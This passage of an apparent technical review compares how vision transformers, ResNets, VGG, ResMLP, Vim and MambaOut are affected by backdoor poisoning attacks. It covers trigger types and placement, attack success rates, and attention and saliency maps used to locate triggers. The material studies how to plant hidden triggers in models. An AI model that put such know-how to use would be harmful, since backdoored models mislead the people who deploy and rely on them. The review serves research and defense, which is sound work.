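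| ViT-Base | 69.6% | 61.4% | 41.8% | 57.6% |
| VGG16 | 63.0% | 55.0% | 12.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 56.2% | 41.8% | 26.0% | 41.3% |
| PatchConvNet | 46.2% | 38.4% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 52.4% | 34.8% | 32.2% | 39.8% |
| ResMLP | 27.0% | 23.2% | 27.8% | 26.0% |

These gaps are much wider, and the two models that use self-attention throughout have the highest means. Subramanya and colleagues suggest that transformer blocks preserve low-level image details deep into the network, which makes the model sensitive to small changes. That would fit the earlier finding that patch tokens in the last layer still resemble their own part of the image.

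The ranking of the models depends on the attack, however. VGG16 came close to ViT-Base on the visible BadNets patch but had the lowest score on warping. Each success rate was measured on 500 images, with 50 test photographs from the source class in each of ten class pairs. The BadNets gap between ViT-Base and VGG16 therefore amounts to 33 images, and a different choice of class pairs might change it considerably. The 17-point gap between ViT-Base and ResNet-50 is harder to attribute to chance.

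What these numbers measure follows from the decision to train only the final linear layer. Let f(x) be the feature vector that the frozen network computes for a source image x, and let δ(x) be the change in that vector when the attacker adds the trigger. The final layer has a weight vector w and a constant b for each class. For a clean image, it should prefer the source class s over the target class t by some margin m(x) > 0:

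(w_s − w_t) · f(x) + b_s − b_t = m(x)

On the triggered image, the target class overtakes the source class if

(w_t − w_s) · δ(x) > m(x)

Training can adjust w and b but not δ(x). The attack works only if the trigger already moves the features of many images in a similar direction, and far enough to overcome the margin. The experiment therefore measures how strongly an unfamiliar patch disturbs features that a network learned from clean data. When all layers are trained, the network can instead learn to detect the trigger, so an architecture's attack success could be low in one setting and high in the other.

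PatchConvNet has an attention readout but scored like ResNet-50, not ViT-Base. But its attention layer was also frozen and had never been trained on images with a trigger, so the result is weak evidence about attention readouts trained on poisoned images.

The success rates in the hidden-trigger column depend on both the quality of the poisons and the susceptibility of the model, because the attacker has to optimize the poisoned images anew for every architecture. If small pixel changes move a transformer's features more easily, the attacker gets better poisons for the transformer. This might explain why CaiT did worse against the hidden trigger than against the visible one. The attack also relies on pretraining. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues maintain a poisoning benchmark that scores attacks separately for transfer learning and for training from scratch.

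The models in the table also differ in size and pretraining. Size alone does not explain the ranking, since ViT-Base has roughly 86 million parameters, ResNet-50 about 25 million and VGG16 about 138 million. Clean accuracy does not explain it either, since PatchConvNet and ResNet-18 have nearly the same mean attack success rate but clean accuracies of 82% and 67%. Pretraining is harder to rule out, because the transformers were pretrained with different data augmentation from the older convolutional networks.

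### Replacing attention with fixed mixing

To isolate the effect of attention, Subramanya and colleagues trained two versions of ViT-Small from scratch on clean ImageNet. One was standard, and the other had ResMLP's fixed patch mixing in place of the self-attention layers but kept the class token, position vectors and normalization. They then ran the same three attacks on both, again training only the final layer on the poisoned data.

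| | Standard ViT-Small | With fixed mixing | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 69.0% | 54.4% | −14.6 |
| Hidden trigger | 56.2% | 37.4% | −18.8 |
| Warping | 27.4% | 20.4% | −7.0 |
| Mean attack success | 50.9% | 37.4% | −13.5 |
| Clean accuracy | 78.2% | 72.7% | −5.5 |

This is the best evidence in the three studies that attention itself matters, because almost everything else stayed the same. The drop in percentage points was larger for the two patch triggers than for warping, as expected from the argument about one token's share of the attention. But the proportional drop was similar for all three triggers, at about a quarter for warping, so the experiment does not establish a weakness specific to patches.

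Attention also doesn't explain the whole difference in attack success between a vision transformer and ResMLP. BadNets had a success rate of 69% against the standard ViT-Small, 54% against the version with fixed mixing and 27% against ResMLP. Replacing attention therefore accounts for about a third of the gap. The rest must come from other differences between the two models, such as the class token, the normalization, the depth or the training recipe. Subramanya and colleagues did not change these one at a time.

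The lower clean accuracy could also explain the difference, because a network that extracts less information from ordinary images may respond less to a trigger, whatever mechanism it uses. A useful control would be a standard ViT-Small with the same 72.7% clean accuracy, perhaps obtained by stopping its training early. If that network still had an attack success rate of about 50%, attention would be the likely cause of the difference. The nearest available comparison is ResNet-50, with a clean accuracy of 73.9%. Its mean attack success rate was 39.8%, only slightly higher than the 37.4% of the transformer without attention.

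### State-space models and other newer comparisons

*Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest newer comparison. It compares Vim, a state-space model, with ResNet-18, DeiT-T and MambaOut. A state-space model processes the image patches as a sequence and updates a running memory at each one. In Vim, the update rules depend on the input, so Vim, like self-attention, can treat the same position differently in different images. MambaOut has a similar block design but lacks this memory. It mixes information through convolutions, and a second branch of each block scales the result.

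They trained all four from scratch on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, repeated each experiment three times, and kept the poisoning rate under 3% for most attacks. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned pretrained models, poisoning 2% of the images for the patch trigger and 1% for a blended-picture trigger.

| Attack success rate | ResNet-18 | DeiT-T | Vim-T | MambaOut-T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, mean of 11 attacks | 91.5% | 62.3% | 71.1% | 43.0% |
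| GTSRB, mean of 10 attacks | 80.5% | 63.4% | 61.5% | 47.6% |
| ImageNet, patch trigger | 75.9% | 95.5% | 99.2% | 35.3% |
| ImageNet, blended picture | 98.6% | 92.2% | 86.4% | 73.3% |

On the small datasets, ResNet-18 was on average the most vulnerable model by a wide margin, the opposite of what Subramanya and colleagues found. But ResNet-18 and DeiT-T were about equally vulnerable to the simplest triggers, a BadNets patch and a blended picture, which worked more than 98% of the time on both. DeiT-T's lower average comes from more elaborate attacks, and some of those results are erratic. ISSBA, which gives every image its own faint trigger, succeeded 1.4% of the time on DeiT-T with CIFAR-10 and 99.95% with GTSRB. The architecture was the same, so this difference must come from the data and the training.

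Differences in the models' accuracy also complicate the comparison. On GTSRB, the ranking by attack success matches the ranking by clean accuracy exactly, from ResNet-18 at 97.2% down to MambaOut at 89.3%, and on CIFAR-10 the two rankings nearly match. Small datasets put models with few built-in assumptions about images at a disadvantage, and a model that has trouble learning the image classes may also have trouble learning a subtle trigger.

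The ImageNet results are more informative because ResNet-18 and DeiT-T have almost identical clean accuracy there, 69.8% and 70.1%. The attack success rate was 20 points higher on DeiT-T with the patch trigger, but 6 points higher on ResNet-18 with the blended picture. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern with the same two architectures. Their gap for the patch trigger was only 5 points, but they poisoned five times as many images, so success rates were probably too close to 100% to show the full difference.

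Lee and colleagues attribute Vim's vulnerability to its memory because MambaOut, which lacks that memory, resisted the patch trigger far better on ImageNet. This resembles the result of replacing attention in ViT-Small, but the comparison is less controlled because they fine-tuned Vim for three epochs and MambaOut for ten. More training would normally help the attacker, so the extra epochs are unlikely to explain the attack's low success on MambaOut. On GTSRB, the BadNets patch instead worked more often on MambaOut (60%) than on Vim (48%).

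Whether a model is convolutional also predicts little about its vulnerability. MambaOut was the most resistant of the four models on average, while ResNet-18, the other convolutional one, was the most vulnerable on both small datasets. *BackdoorBench* found differences among convolutional networks too when it compared a ResNet, VGG19 and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. BadNets worked especially well on VGG19, while attacks that adapt the trigger to each image, including warping, generally worked less well on it than on the other two. Subramanya and colleagues found the same pattern with VGG16.

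To find a cause, *BackdoorBench* fed each network a set of images, half of them triggered, and identified the images that activated each unit most strongly. For each layer, it recorded the highest share of triggered images among any unit's top activations. These shares were stable in the ResNet and ConvNeXt but erratic in VGG19, which suggests that shortcut connections may help carry the backdoor signal forward. Vision transformers also have shortcut connections, so part of any gap between a transformer and a VGG network could come from these connections rather than from attention.

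*BackdoorBench* includes ViT-B/16 as well as convolutional networks, and covers four datasets and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. However, its analysis of architectures leaves out the transformer, whose results appear on the project's leaderboard. The benchmark also does not match the models' clean accuracy, which on Tiny ImageNet is 77% for ViT-B/16 and 58% for the ResNet. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites the leaderboard as evidence that defenses work much less well on vision transformers, which is a separate question from how easily the attack succeeds.

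Pretraining may also change which trigger works best. *BadRes* (2022) tested BEiT, a vision transformer pretrained to predict hidden parts of images. Blended triggers succeeded 90.75% of the time, more often than pasted patches. The proposed reason is that BEiT had practice coping with missing regions. This is plausible, but testing it would require a ResNet with similar pretraining, or at least a BEiT without the masking.

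Patch size may also matter. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) studied attacks on merged models, which combine the weights of several fine-tuned ones, and found that ViT-L-14 resisted them better than ViT-B-32. Both are image encoders used in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and the last number in each name is the patch width in pixels. The paper suggests that it is hard to optimize a strong trigger smaller than 14 by 14 pixels. Another possible reason is that smaller patches produce more tokens, so the softmax gives a trigger token a smaller share of the attention. On a 224-pixel image, ViT-B-32 has 49 patch tokens and ViT-L-14 has 256. A trigger token with a score advantage of 5 would receive about 76% of the attention among 49 tokens and 37% among 256. But ViT-L is also a much larger model, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of patch size from that of model size.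 Lee and colleagues found that a larger Vim was also less vulnerable, with the patch trigger's success falling from 99% to 82%, and patch size was not the obvious difference there.

*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) argues for the reverse of the usual view. It attacked segmentation models, which label every pixel, on a dataset of driving scenes. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, was about as vulnerable as ConvNeXt. For ViT-B and DeiT, the paper argues that mixing information across the whole image can weaken a small trigger's signal and make a reliable backdoor harder to learn, but it does not test this interpretation. The task may matter more than the architecture, because an attack on a segmentation model has to change the output at many positions, and capturing one class token would not be enough.

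### Why results for spread triggers disagree

Across these studies, a spread trigger can make the transformer look far safer, slightly safer or less safe than a ResNet.

| Study and trigger | Training on the poisoned data | Transformer | ResNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doan and colleagues, warping, CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | DeiT, 99.99% | ResNet-18, 99.9% |
| Lee and colleagues, warping, CIFAR-10 | From scratch | DeiT-T, 27.4% | ResNet-18, 94.5% |
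| Subramanya and colleagues, warping, ImageNet | Final layer only | ViT-Base, 41.8% | ResNet-50, 32.2% |
| Yuan and colleagues, blending at 0.02, ImageNet | Fine-tuning, one epoch | DeiT-S, 21.6% | ResNet-50, 94.7% |
| Yuan and colleagues, blending at 0.04, ImageNet | Fine-tuning, one epoch | DeiT-S, 94.8% | ResNet-50, 99.9% |

The first two rows use the same dataset and kind of trigger, but DeiT's success rate differs by more than 70 points between them, compared with about 5 for ResNet-18. Pretraining is probably the main reason for DeiT's gap, although poisoning rates and model sizes also differed. A warp changes only the spatial arrangement of the image, and a transformer has to learn spatial structure from data. CIFAR-10's 50,000 small images may not be enough for that, but the pretrained DeiT had already learned this structure before Doan and colleagues fine-tuned it.

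The third row's result is explained by frozen features. Neither network's features were trained to detect the warp, so the attack's success depends on how far the warp happens to shift them. The shift in ViT-Base's features was somewhat more useful to the attacker than the shift in ResNet-50's, and training could not change either model's features. The other rows measure how well a network learns to detect the trigger, so the models can easily rank in a different order there.

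Blending works differently, and its strength matters a great deal. A picture blended in at 0.02 leaves a very weak signal at every point of the image, and the model has to add these signals up. A ResNet's final averaging step does this. A transformer can learn to do the same but may need more training or a stronger signal. No study has tested this explanation directly, but it fits how quickly the gap shrank at 0.04 and the smaller gap for blending that Lee and colleagues found on ImageNet.

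In two ImageNet experiments, pretrained DeiTs learned faint blended pictures as triggers less readily than pretrained ResNets did. For warping triggers, the training procedure mattered more than the model family. These results therefore don't support a single claim about how the two architectures respond to spread triggers.

### What a fair comparison would need

The two networks should have similar size, clean accuracy and pretraining. Gu, Tresp and Qin trained such a pair, a DeiT-small and a ResNet-50, for their work on adversarial patches. An experimenter could fine-tune all layers of both on the same poisoned images, choosing each model's learning rate by clean accuracy alone. The ResNets lost more clean accuracy in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, which suggests that a shared learning rate can suit one architecture better than the other.

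It would be better to test each model at a range of poisoning rates, perhaps from 0.01% to 10%, than at a single rate, because nearly every patch trigger works at 10% and some fail completely at 1%. The experimenter can then compare the poisoning rates at which each model's attack success rate reaches 50%. Each rate needs several repetitions with different poisoned images. The experimenter should also report how often the model classifies clean images as the target class, so that a general bias toward that class is not mistaken for a working trigger.

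If DeiT-small reached 50% attack success at a clearly lower poisoning rate than ResNet-50 in nearly every repetition, that would show it is easier to backdoor with that trigger. Repeating the test with an aligned square, a shifted square and a blended picture would show whether the difference is specific to the patch grid. Attributing the difference to attention would also require showing that replacing attention with fixed mixing raises the required poisoning rate without changing clean accuracy.

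The closest existing result is the ImageNet experiment by Lee and colleagues. DeiT-T and ResNet-18 had nearly equal clean accuracy, but the patch trigger succeeded 96% of the time on DeiT-T and 76% on ResNet-18. The experiment used one poisoning rate per trigger, and the two models had different pretraining recipes.

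## Experiments that move the trigger

In the poisoning experiments described so far, the trigger stayed in the same place in training and at test time. They therefore can't show whether a model has learned "a white square" or "a white square in this corner". To find out, an experimenter trains the backdoor with the trigger in one location, puts it somewhere else in the test images and measures the attack success rate again. Repeating this at n locations gives an average:

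average success = (1/n) · Σ_i ASR_i

Here ASR_i is the attack success rate with the trigger at location i. The average over all n locations is 100% for a backdoor that works everywhere and close to zero, about 1/n, for one that works only at the location where it was trained.

*PASTA* introduced this average as the "trigger radiating effect" and reports that the effect is large in vision transformers and almost absent in convolutional networks.

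### A wide response in a transformer

*PASTA* used two kinds of trigger. A replacing trigger overwrites the pixels underneath, like a pasted square. An added trigger is summed with the existing pixel values, so it can be faint. The paper measures a trigger's strength by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values. A 16 by 16 color pattern has 768 values, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a norm of 1 means a typical change of 1/√768, or about 3.6% of the brightness range.

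| Model and dataset | Trigger | Trained location | Locations tested | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small CNN, CIFAR-10 | 3 by 3, replacing or added | Top left or center | 900, one pixel apart | About 10% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 3 by 3, replacing | Top left | First 10 steps each way, one pixel apart | 5.0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 9 by 9, replacing | Top left | First 30 steps each way, one pixel apart | 7.5% |
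| ViT, ImageNet | 16 by 16, added, norm 1 | Center | 196, 16 pixels apart | 79.8% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 16 by 16, replacing, norm 20 | Center | 196, 16 pixels apart | 99.3% |

The small CNN's 10% is what chance would produce. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so if the test images include some from the target class, about a tenth of the images are classified as that class whatever the trigger does. The trained location is one of 900, so it adds only 0.1 points. Moving the trigger by even a few pixels disabled most of the backdoor.

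In the ViT, triggers trained at the center were clearly weaker in the four corner patches. This hardly affected the replacing trigger's average success rate. Its 0.7% failure rate is equivalent to failing at 1.4 of the 196 locations, so even if all the failures were in the corners, the attack still succeeded there about two thirds of the time. The faint trigger's 20% failure rate is equivalent to failing at 40 locations, so it must also have failed in many places outside the corners.

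Stronger triggers worked in more places. As the norm of an added trigger at the center rose from 0.5 to 4, average success rose from 67.0% to 98.9%. This may be because a stronger trigger changes the token's content vector more while the position vector stays the same size, so position should affect the attention scores less.

The trained location mattered too. A faint trigger trained in the top left corner worked well only in the top row and the leftmost column, which together contain 27 of the 196 image patches. The position vectors may also explain this pattern. Dosovitskiy and colleagues observed that image patches in the same row or column have similar learned position vectors, so moving a trigger along its own row would change its position vector less than moving it diagonally. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by swapping position vectors in a backdoored model, although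 that would be simple to do.

*PASTA* also trained a trigger of norm 1 in two alternating locations. Three pairs of locations away from the edges raised average success to roughly 90%, but a pair of opposite corners gave only 68.8%. The paper says the corner pair affected just 19% of the image patches. But for the average to reach 68.8%, the trigger must have succeeded about 61% of the time in the remaining patches, so the paper evidently counts a patch as affected only above some high success rate. The attack it proposes uses nine training locations.

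### A plain trigger that did not travel

A later comparison in the same paper had very different results. ViT-Base was fine-tuned on four datasets with several existing attacks, and their triggers were then moved across the image. BadNets used a trigger of 16 by 16 pixels, the size of one image patch. BadViT, the attack by Yuan and colleagues, optimizes the trigger to attract attention, and DBIA uses a larger optimized trigger of 48 by 48 pixels.

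| Average success in ViT-Base | Ten ImageNet classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 14.3% | 14.5% | 11.2% | 1.2% |
| DBIA | 13.5% | 34.1% | 51.3% | 2.3% |
| BadViT | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

In its trained location, the BadNets trigger worked at least 97.8% of the time on every dataset. Elsewhere it did very little, except on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1% and the trigger kept a noticeable effect across the image. On ImageNet, the trained location accounts for 0.5 of the 1.2 points. The 14% on the two ten-class datasets is barely above the 10.5% expected from a trigger that works in only one place, if the test images again include the target class.

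The effect of a plain patch trigger can depend on its position almost as much in a vision transformer as in a CNN. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.3% from the first experiment, which also used ImageNet and a 16-by-16-pixel trigger that replaced part of the image.

*PASTA* attributes BadViT's high averages to the size of its perturbation, but the paper's own measurements contradict this. On the ten ImageNet classes, the BadNets and BadViT triggers had nearly equal norms (42.15 and 42.05), yet BadNets averaged 14% success and BadViT 100%. DBIA's trigger had a much larger norm, about 227, but its average success was slightly below that of BadNets. These norms can't be compared with the norm of 20 in the first experiment. A 16 by 16 color patch with values between 0 and 1 cannot have a norm above 27.7, so the later figures must use another scale.

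Training location is a better candidate explanation. If the BadNets trigger was trained in the top left corner, where the paper placed triggers when it measured their visibility, its narrow response would resemble the faint corner trigger's. A trigger that worked perfectly, but only in one row and one column, would average 13.8%, close to the results on the ten-class datasets. The ImageNet average of 1.2% is too low for even that much spread.

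The pattern may also matter. The first experiment used a random pattern, and hardly any natural photograph contains a patch of colored noise, so the model can treat such a patch as a sign of the target class anywhere without making mistakes on clean images. If the pattern resembles something that does occur in photographs, using its location as well would help the model avoid those mistakes. BadViT's optimization could also produce a trigger that works in any location, by finding a pattern that stands out from ordinary content. Training with each of the two patterns at the center and in a corner, with everything else fixed, would separate the effects of pattern and training position, but the paper didn't test all four combinations.

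### Why shared filters suggest the opposite

Based on the architectures alone, one would expect the ResNet to ignore the trigger's location, because it applies the same filters across the image and averages their outputs at the end. A vision transformer has position vectors, so it can tie a trigger to one place.

*PASTA* attributes its results to self-attention's ability to relate distant image patches. This ability lets a trigger influence the prediction from far away, but a model can still respond to the trigger only when it is in the right position.

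The small CNN is a poor test of the argument about shared filters because it ends in two dense layers. These have a separate weight for each feature at each position, so they can easily learn to respond to a trigger in only one place. In *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022) tested whether this explains position sensitivity by training pairs of networks that differed mainly in whether global average pooling replaced the step that passes every position to the dense layers. For CIFAR-10, they added an 8 by 8 random pattern to 100 images, in the upper left corner, the middle or the lower right corner, and ran each experiment ten times.

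Even with pooling, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time only when the training and test locations matched. In three of the mismatched cases, pooling raised the success rate slightly, to 33%. Poisoning many more images hardly helped. In a large network for recognizing spoken words, however, replacing the dense layers with pooling made the trigger, a short high-pitched tone, work at the beginning, middle or end of a recording, regardless of its position in training. Dense layers can therefore cause position sensitivity, but removing them from the image network did not eliminate it.

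Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, identified the border of the image as another source of position information. A standard convolution centers its filter on each pixel and fills in zeros outside the image. With a filter five pixels wide, a pixel in the middle of a row contributes to five outputs, but the first pixel contributes to only three, because the other two would lie outside the image. A filter's output can therefore depend on position, because its response to an edge pixel can fall outside the image and be lost. A network with one convolutional layer, a single 5 by 5 filter and global max pooling could perfectly distinguish a picture in the top left corner from the same picture in the bottom right.

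Deeper layers carry this location information inward from the border. When Kayhan and van Gemert surrounded the pictures with a black margin, a ResNet-18 could still tell the two locations apart 128 pixels from the border. No pixel in a 224 by 224 image is more than 112 pixels from a border, so a ResNet can in principle detect where a trigger is anywhere in the image. Their networks were trained to report location, however, so the experiment shows that the information is available but not that a backdoor will use it.

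### Convolutional backdoors in the wrong place

Tests suggest that backdoored convolutional networks use the trigger's position, at least when every poisoned image has the trigger in the same spot. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with a 3 by 3 square in the lower right corner of the poisoned images. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%.

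They then mirrored the whole test image left to right instead of changing only the trigger. This moved a similar square to the opposite corner and reduced the attack's success rate to 1.1% on VGG-19 and 0.8% on ResNet-34, while clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Mirroring also reverses the trigger's pattern, but it does not destroy backdoors in general, since another attack with a symmetrical trigger still worked 98.8% of the time on mirrored images. ResNet-34 ends in global average pooling, so dense layers tied to position cannot explain its result.

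The training procedure made this sensitivity more likely. Random cropping would normally shift the trigger by a few pixels from one training pass to the next. Li and colleagues cropped the images first and added the square afterwards, so it was always in the same place during training.

When the poisoned images were randomly mirrored, shrunk and padded during training, the square trigger worked 100% of the time on both networks after every transformation tested. Convolutional networks can evidently learn a trigger that works in different places, but they don't do so reliably when the trigger stays in the same place in the training images.

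Experiments differ on how far a trigger trained in one location can move and still work. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019), a butterfly pattern trained in the bottom left corner succeeded 99.7% of the time there, but 4.1%, 47.8% and 14.4% of the time in three other locations. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) found that a trigger on CIFAR-10 stayed effective across a fairly broad region around its trained location. The claim in *PASTA* that the effect does not exist in convolutional networks is therefore too strong, although none of these image experiments found a trigger that worked across the whole image after training in one place.

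### Different steps, sizes and starting points

*PASTA* also used different step sizes to scan the two architectures. The ViT's trigger always moved by 16 pixels, from one image patch exactly onto another, so only its position vector changed. The CNN triggers moved one pixel at a time. ResNet-18 shrinks a 224-pixel image to a grid seven cells wide, so its layers treat the image the same way only after a shift of 32 pixels. Smaller shifts change how the trigger lines up with the positions the filters sample.

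A fairer scan would move the trigger in one-pixel steps for both models, and also in steps of 16 pixels for the ViT and 32 for the ResNet. The ViT's backdoor might work much less often when the trigger is out of line with the patch grid, as Gu, Tresp and Qin found with adversarial patches. But the backdoor may not behave the same way, because the model learns to recognize the trigger during training.

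The ResNet-18 scan also tested only the 900 trigger positions nearest the top left corner, about 2% of the 46,656 positions where a 9 by 9 trigger fits in a 224 by 224 image. An average success rate of 7.5% over those 900 positions is equivalent to complete success in about 68 of them, roughly an eight by eight block. If the trigger failed everywhere else, the average over the full image would be below 0.2%. The partial scan therefore probably overstates the ResNet's average success rate, although the trigger could also work at more distant positions that the scan did not cover.

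Two other differences favor the ViT. Its trigger covered 0.5% of the image, compared with 0.16% for the larger ResNet trigger and 0.02% for the smaller one. The ResNet's trigger was also trained only in a corner, next to the borders that reveal location, while the ViT's highest averages came from triggers trained at the center. The contrast looks smaller when the ResNet is compared with the ViT's corner result, with its single row and column.

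In *DETOUR*, the same team (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the measurement on DETR, an object detector that passes the output of a ResNet through a transformer. They trained the detector to label every object as a person when a trigger appeared in the top left corner of a 640 by 640 image. Over 144 locations spread across the image, the average success rate was 3.6% to 4.4% for triggers 10 to 40 pixels wide, and 5.9% for one 50 pixels wide. In a small area next to the trained corner, the 50-pixel trigger averaged 83%, whether it moved in steps of two, three or four pixels.

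Liu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor does not depend on alignment with a patch grid. This is less surprising in DETR than it would be in a ViT, because DETR's tokens come from overlapping convolutional filters and have no sharp patch boundaries. The low averages over the whole image are more informative, because DETR's transformer relates all parts of the image through self-attention, yet the trigger worked mainly near where it was trained. The result doesn't carry over directly to classifiers, since relabeling every object is harder than changing one prediction, but it shows that self-attention alone is not enough to make a trigger work everywhere.

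## What attention and saliency maps show on triggered images

Success rates at different locations show where a trigger works, but not how it affects the prediction. To study this, researchers often map the image regions that led to the model's prediction. The softmax allows a backdoored transformer to give most of its attention to the trigger. If it does, an attention map should have a bright spot there.

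Subramanya and colleagues found such bright spots in a vision transformer but not in ResNet-50, and they consider this an inherent difference between the architectures. Whether they are right depends on what the maps measure and which layers could change during training on the poisoned images.

### Attention rollout

The simplest attention map averages the class token's attention weights over the heads of a single layer and arranges the 196 weights for the image patches in a 14 by 14 grid. This map can mislead in later layers, because each token already holds content from other tokens. A high weight on the token for the lower right corner doesn't prove that the information came from that corner.

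In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tested how well attention weights reflect each word's influence on a six-layer language model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these changes with the class token's attention weights. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer and 0.29 in the last.

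Their remedy, attention rollout, traces attention back through all the layers. If W_l is the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, then

A_l = 0.5 · W_l + 0.5 · I

R = A_L · … · A_2 · A_1

The identity matrix represents the shortcut connection, which carries each token's existing content forward. The map is the class token's row of R. In the last layer, rollout raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.71.

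A small example is a transformer with two layers and three tokens: the class token, a trigger token and a background token. Only four rows of its attention weights affect the final map.

| Token and layer | Weight on class token | Weight on trigger token | Weight on background token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class token, layer 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Class token, layer 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Trigger token, layer 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
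| Background token, layer 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

After averaging with the identity matrix, the class token's row in layer 2 is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The three rows of layer 1 become (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The class token's rollout weights are then

trigger: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.32

background: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.28

In a map of layer 2 alone, the trigger is three times as bright as the background. In the rollout map, they are almost equally bright because the class token had already received a lot of background information in layer 1.

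The result also depends on assuming that attention and the shortcut contribute equally. Raghu and colleagues found that the class token of ViT-Base changes little in the first half of the network and a lot in the second, so an equal split probably fits neither half. If attention supplied 80% of the class token's content in layer 2 of the example, the rollout weights would be 0.45 for the trigger and 0.27 for the background.

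Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the small network that processes each token after attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as describing propagation through attention, not how the hidden states evolve. Abnar and Zuidema themselves urged caution. On a second language model, which classifies sentence sentiment, the last-layer correlation with input gradients was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

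### Maps that use the class score

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that plain rollout produces the same map whichever class the model predicts. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) give this as their reason for using a gradient-weighted version, GradRollout, in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, an earlier version of their work. GradRollout multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to that weight, averages over the heads, and then combines the layers.

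The multiplication changes what a bright spot means. Suppose a head outputs Σ_j α_j v_j for the class token, and let g be the gradient of the target class's score y with respect to that output. Then ∂y/∂α_j = g · v_j, and the weighted entry for token j is

α_j · (g · v_j)

GradRollout multiplies each attention weight by the push that the token's value vector gives toward the target class. If the trigger token has 2% of the attention and a push of 50, its entry is 1.0. An ordinary token with 0.5% of the attention and a push of 1 has an entry of 0.005. The trigger is then 200 times as bright, though it has only four times the attention. A bright trigger in a GradRollout map therefore does not by itself show that attention concentrates on the trigger.

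For convolutional networks, the usual choice is Grad-CAM. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) used it in *SentiNet*, a method for detecting small malicious regions in images. Let F_k(i, j) be the output of filter k at cell (i, j) of a late layer with Z cells, and let y_c be the score for class c. Grad-CAM first computes an importance for each filter and then a weighted sum in each cell:

β_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y_c/∂F_k(i, j)

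map(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k β_k F_k(i, j))

A ResNet averages each filter's output over 49 cells and passes the averages to a linear classifier. The gradient of the score for class c with respect to every cell of filter k is therefore w_ck/49, where w_ck is the classifier's weight for that filter. The map shows how much each cell adds to that score, with negative contributions set to zero.

| Map | Ingredients | Depends on the chosen class | Grid for a 224-pixel image |
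| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | No | 14 by 14 in ViT-Base |
| GradRollout | Attention weights and gradients | Yes | 14 by 14 in ViT-Base |
| Grad-CAM | Activations of a late layer and gradients | Yes | 7 by 7 in ResNet-50 |

### A hidden trigger in ViT-Base and ResNet-50

Subramanya and colleagues compared maps under the hidden-trigger attack, in which the 30 by 30 pixel trigger first appears at test time. They chose this attack because the trigger should be harder to associate with the target class when it is absent from the training data. As in their other experiments, they trained only the final linear layer on the poisoned data.

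In example images that Subramanya and colleagues chose at random from successful attacks, the GradRollout maps of ViT-Base clearly highlighted the trigger, while the brightest region of ResNet-50's Grad-CAM maps did not include it. They did not count how often the brightest region covered the trigger. However, blocking that region sharply reduced the attack success rate on ViT-Base but not on ResNet-50.

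Each architecture had its own kind of map, so the contrast could come from the methods. The earlier version of the work partly addresses this concern by also trying Full-Gradient maps on the convolutional networks. These maps combine the importance of input pixels with that of individual units and are usually sharper than Grad-CAM, but they missed the trigger too. However, no method was used on both architectures, and ResMLP, the model most resistant to the attacks, had no map because it has no attention weights for rollout and Subramanya and colleagues considered Grad-CAM unsuitable for a network without convolutional structure.

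Occlusion would be a fairer test. With either model, an experimenter could cover one small square of the image at a time and record how far the target class's score falls. Abnar and Zuidema checked their attention maps in a similar way, hiding words instead of image squares.

The difference in resolution may also have mattered. Each cell of ResNet-50's map corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, about the size of the trigger, while each cell of ViT-Base's map corresponds to one 16 pixels wide. Raghu and colleagues also found that ViT tokens are more specific to their own part of the image.

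Alternatively, the trigger may have worked mainly by lowering the source class's score. Suppose a photograph of a mountain bike scores 12 for "mountain bike" and 10 for "iPod", and the trigger lowers the first score to 9 without changing the second. The model now answers "iPod". But if the trigger left every cell's contribution to the iPod score unchanged, the Grad-CAM map for "iPod" would look the same as it did without the trigger. A map of the difference between the two scores would reveal the trigger.

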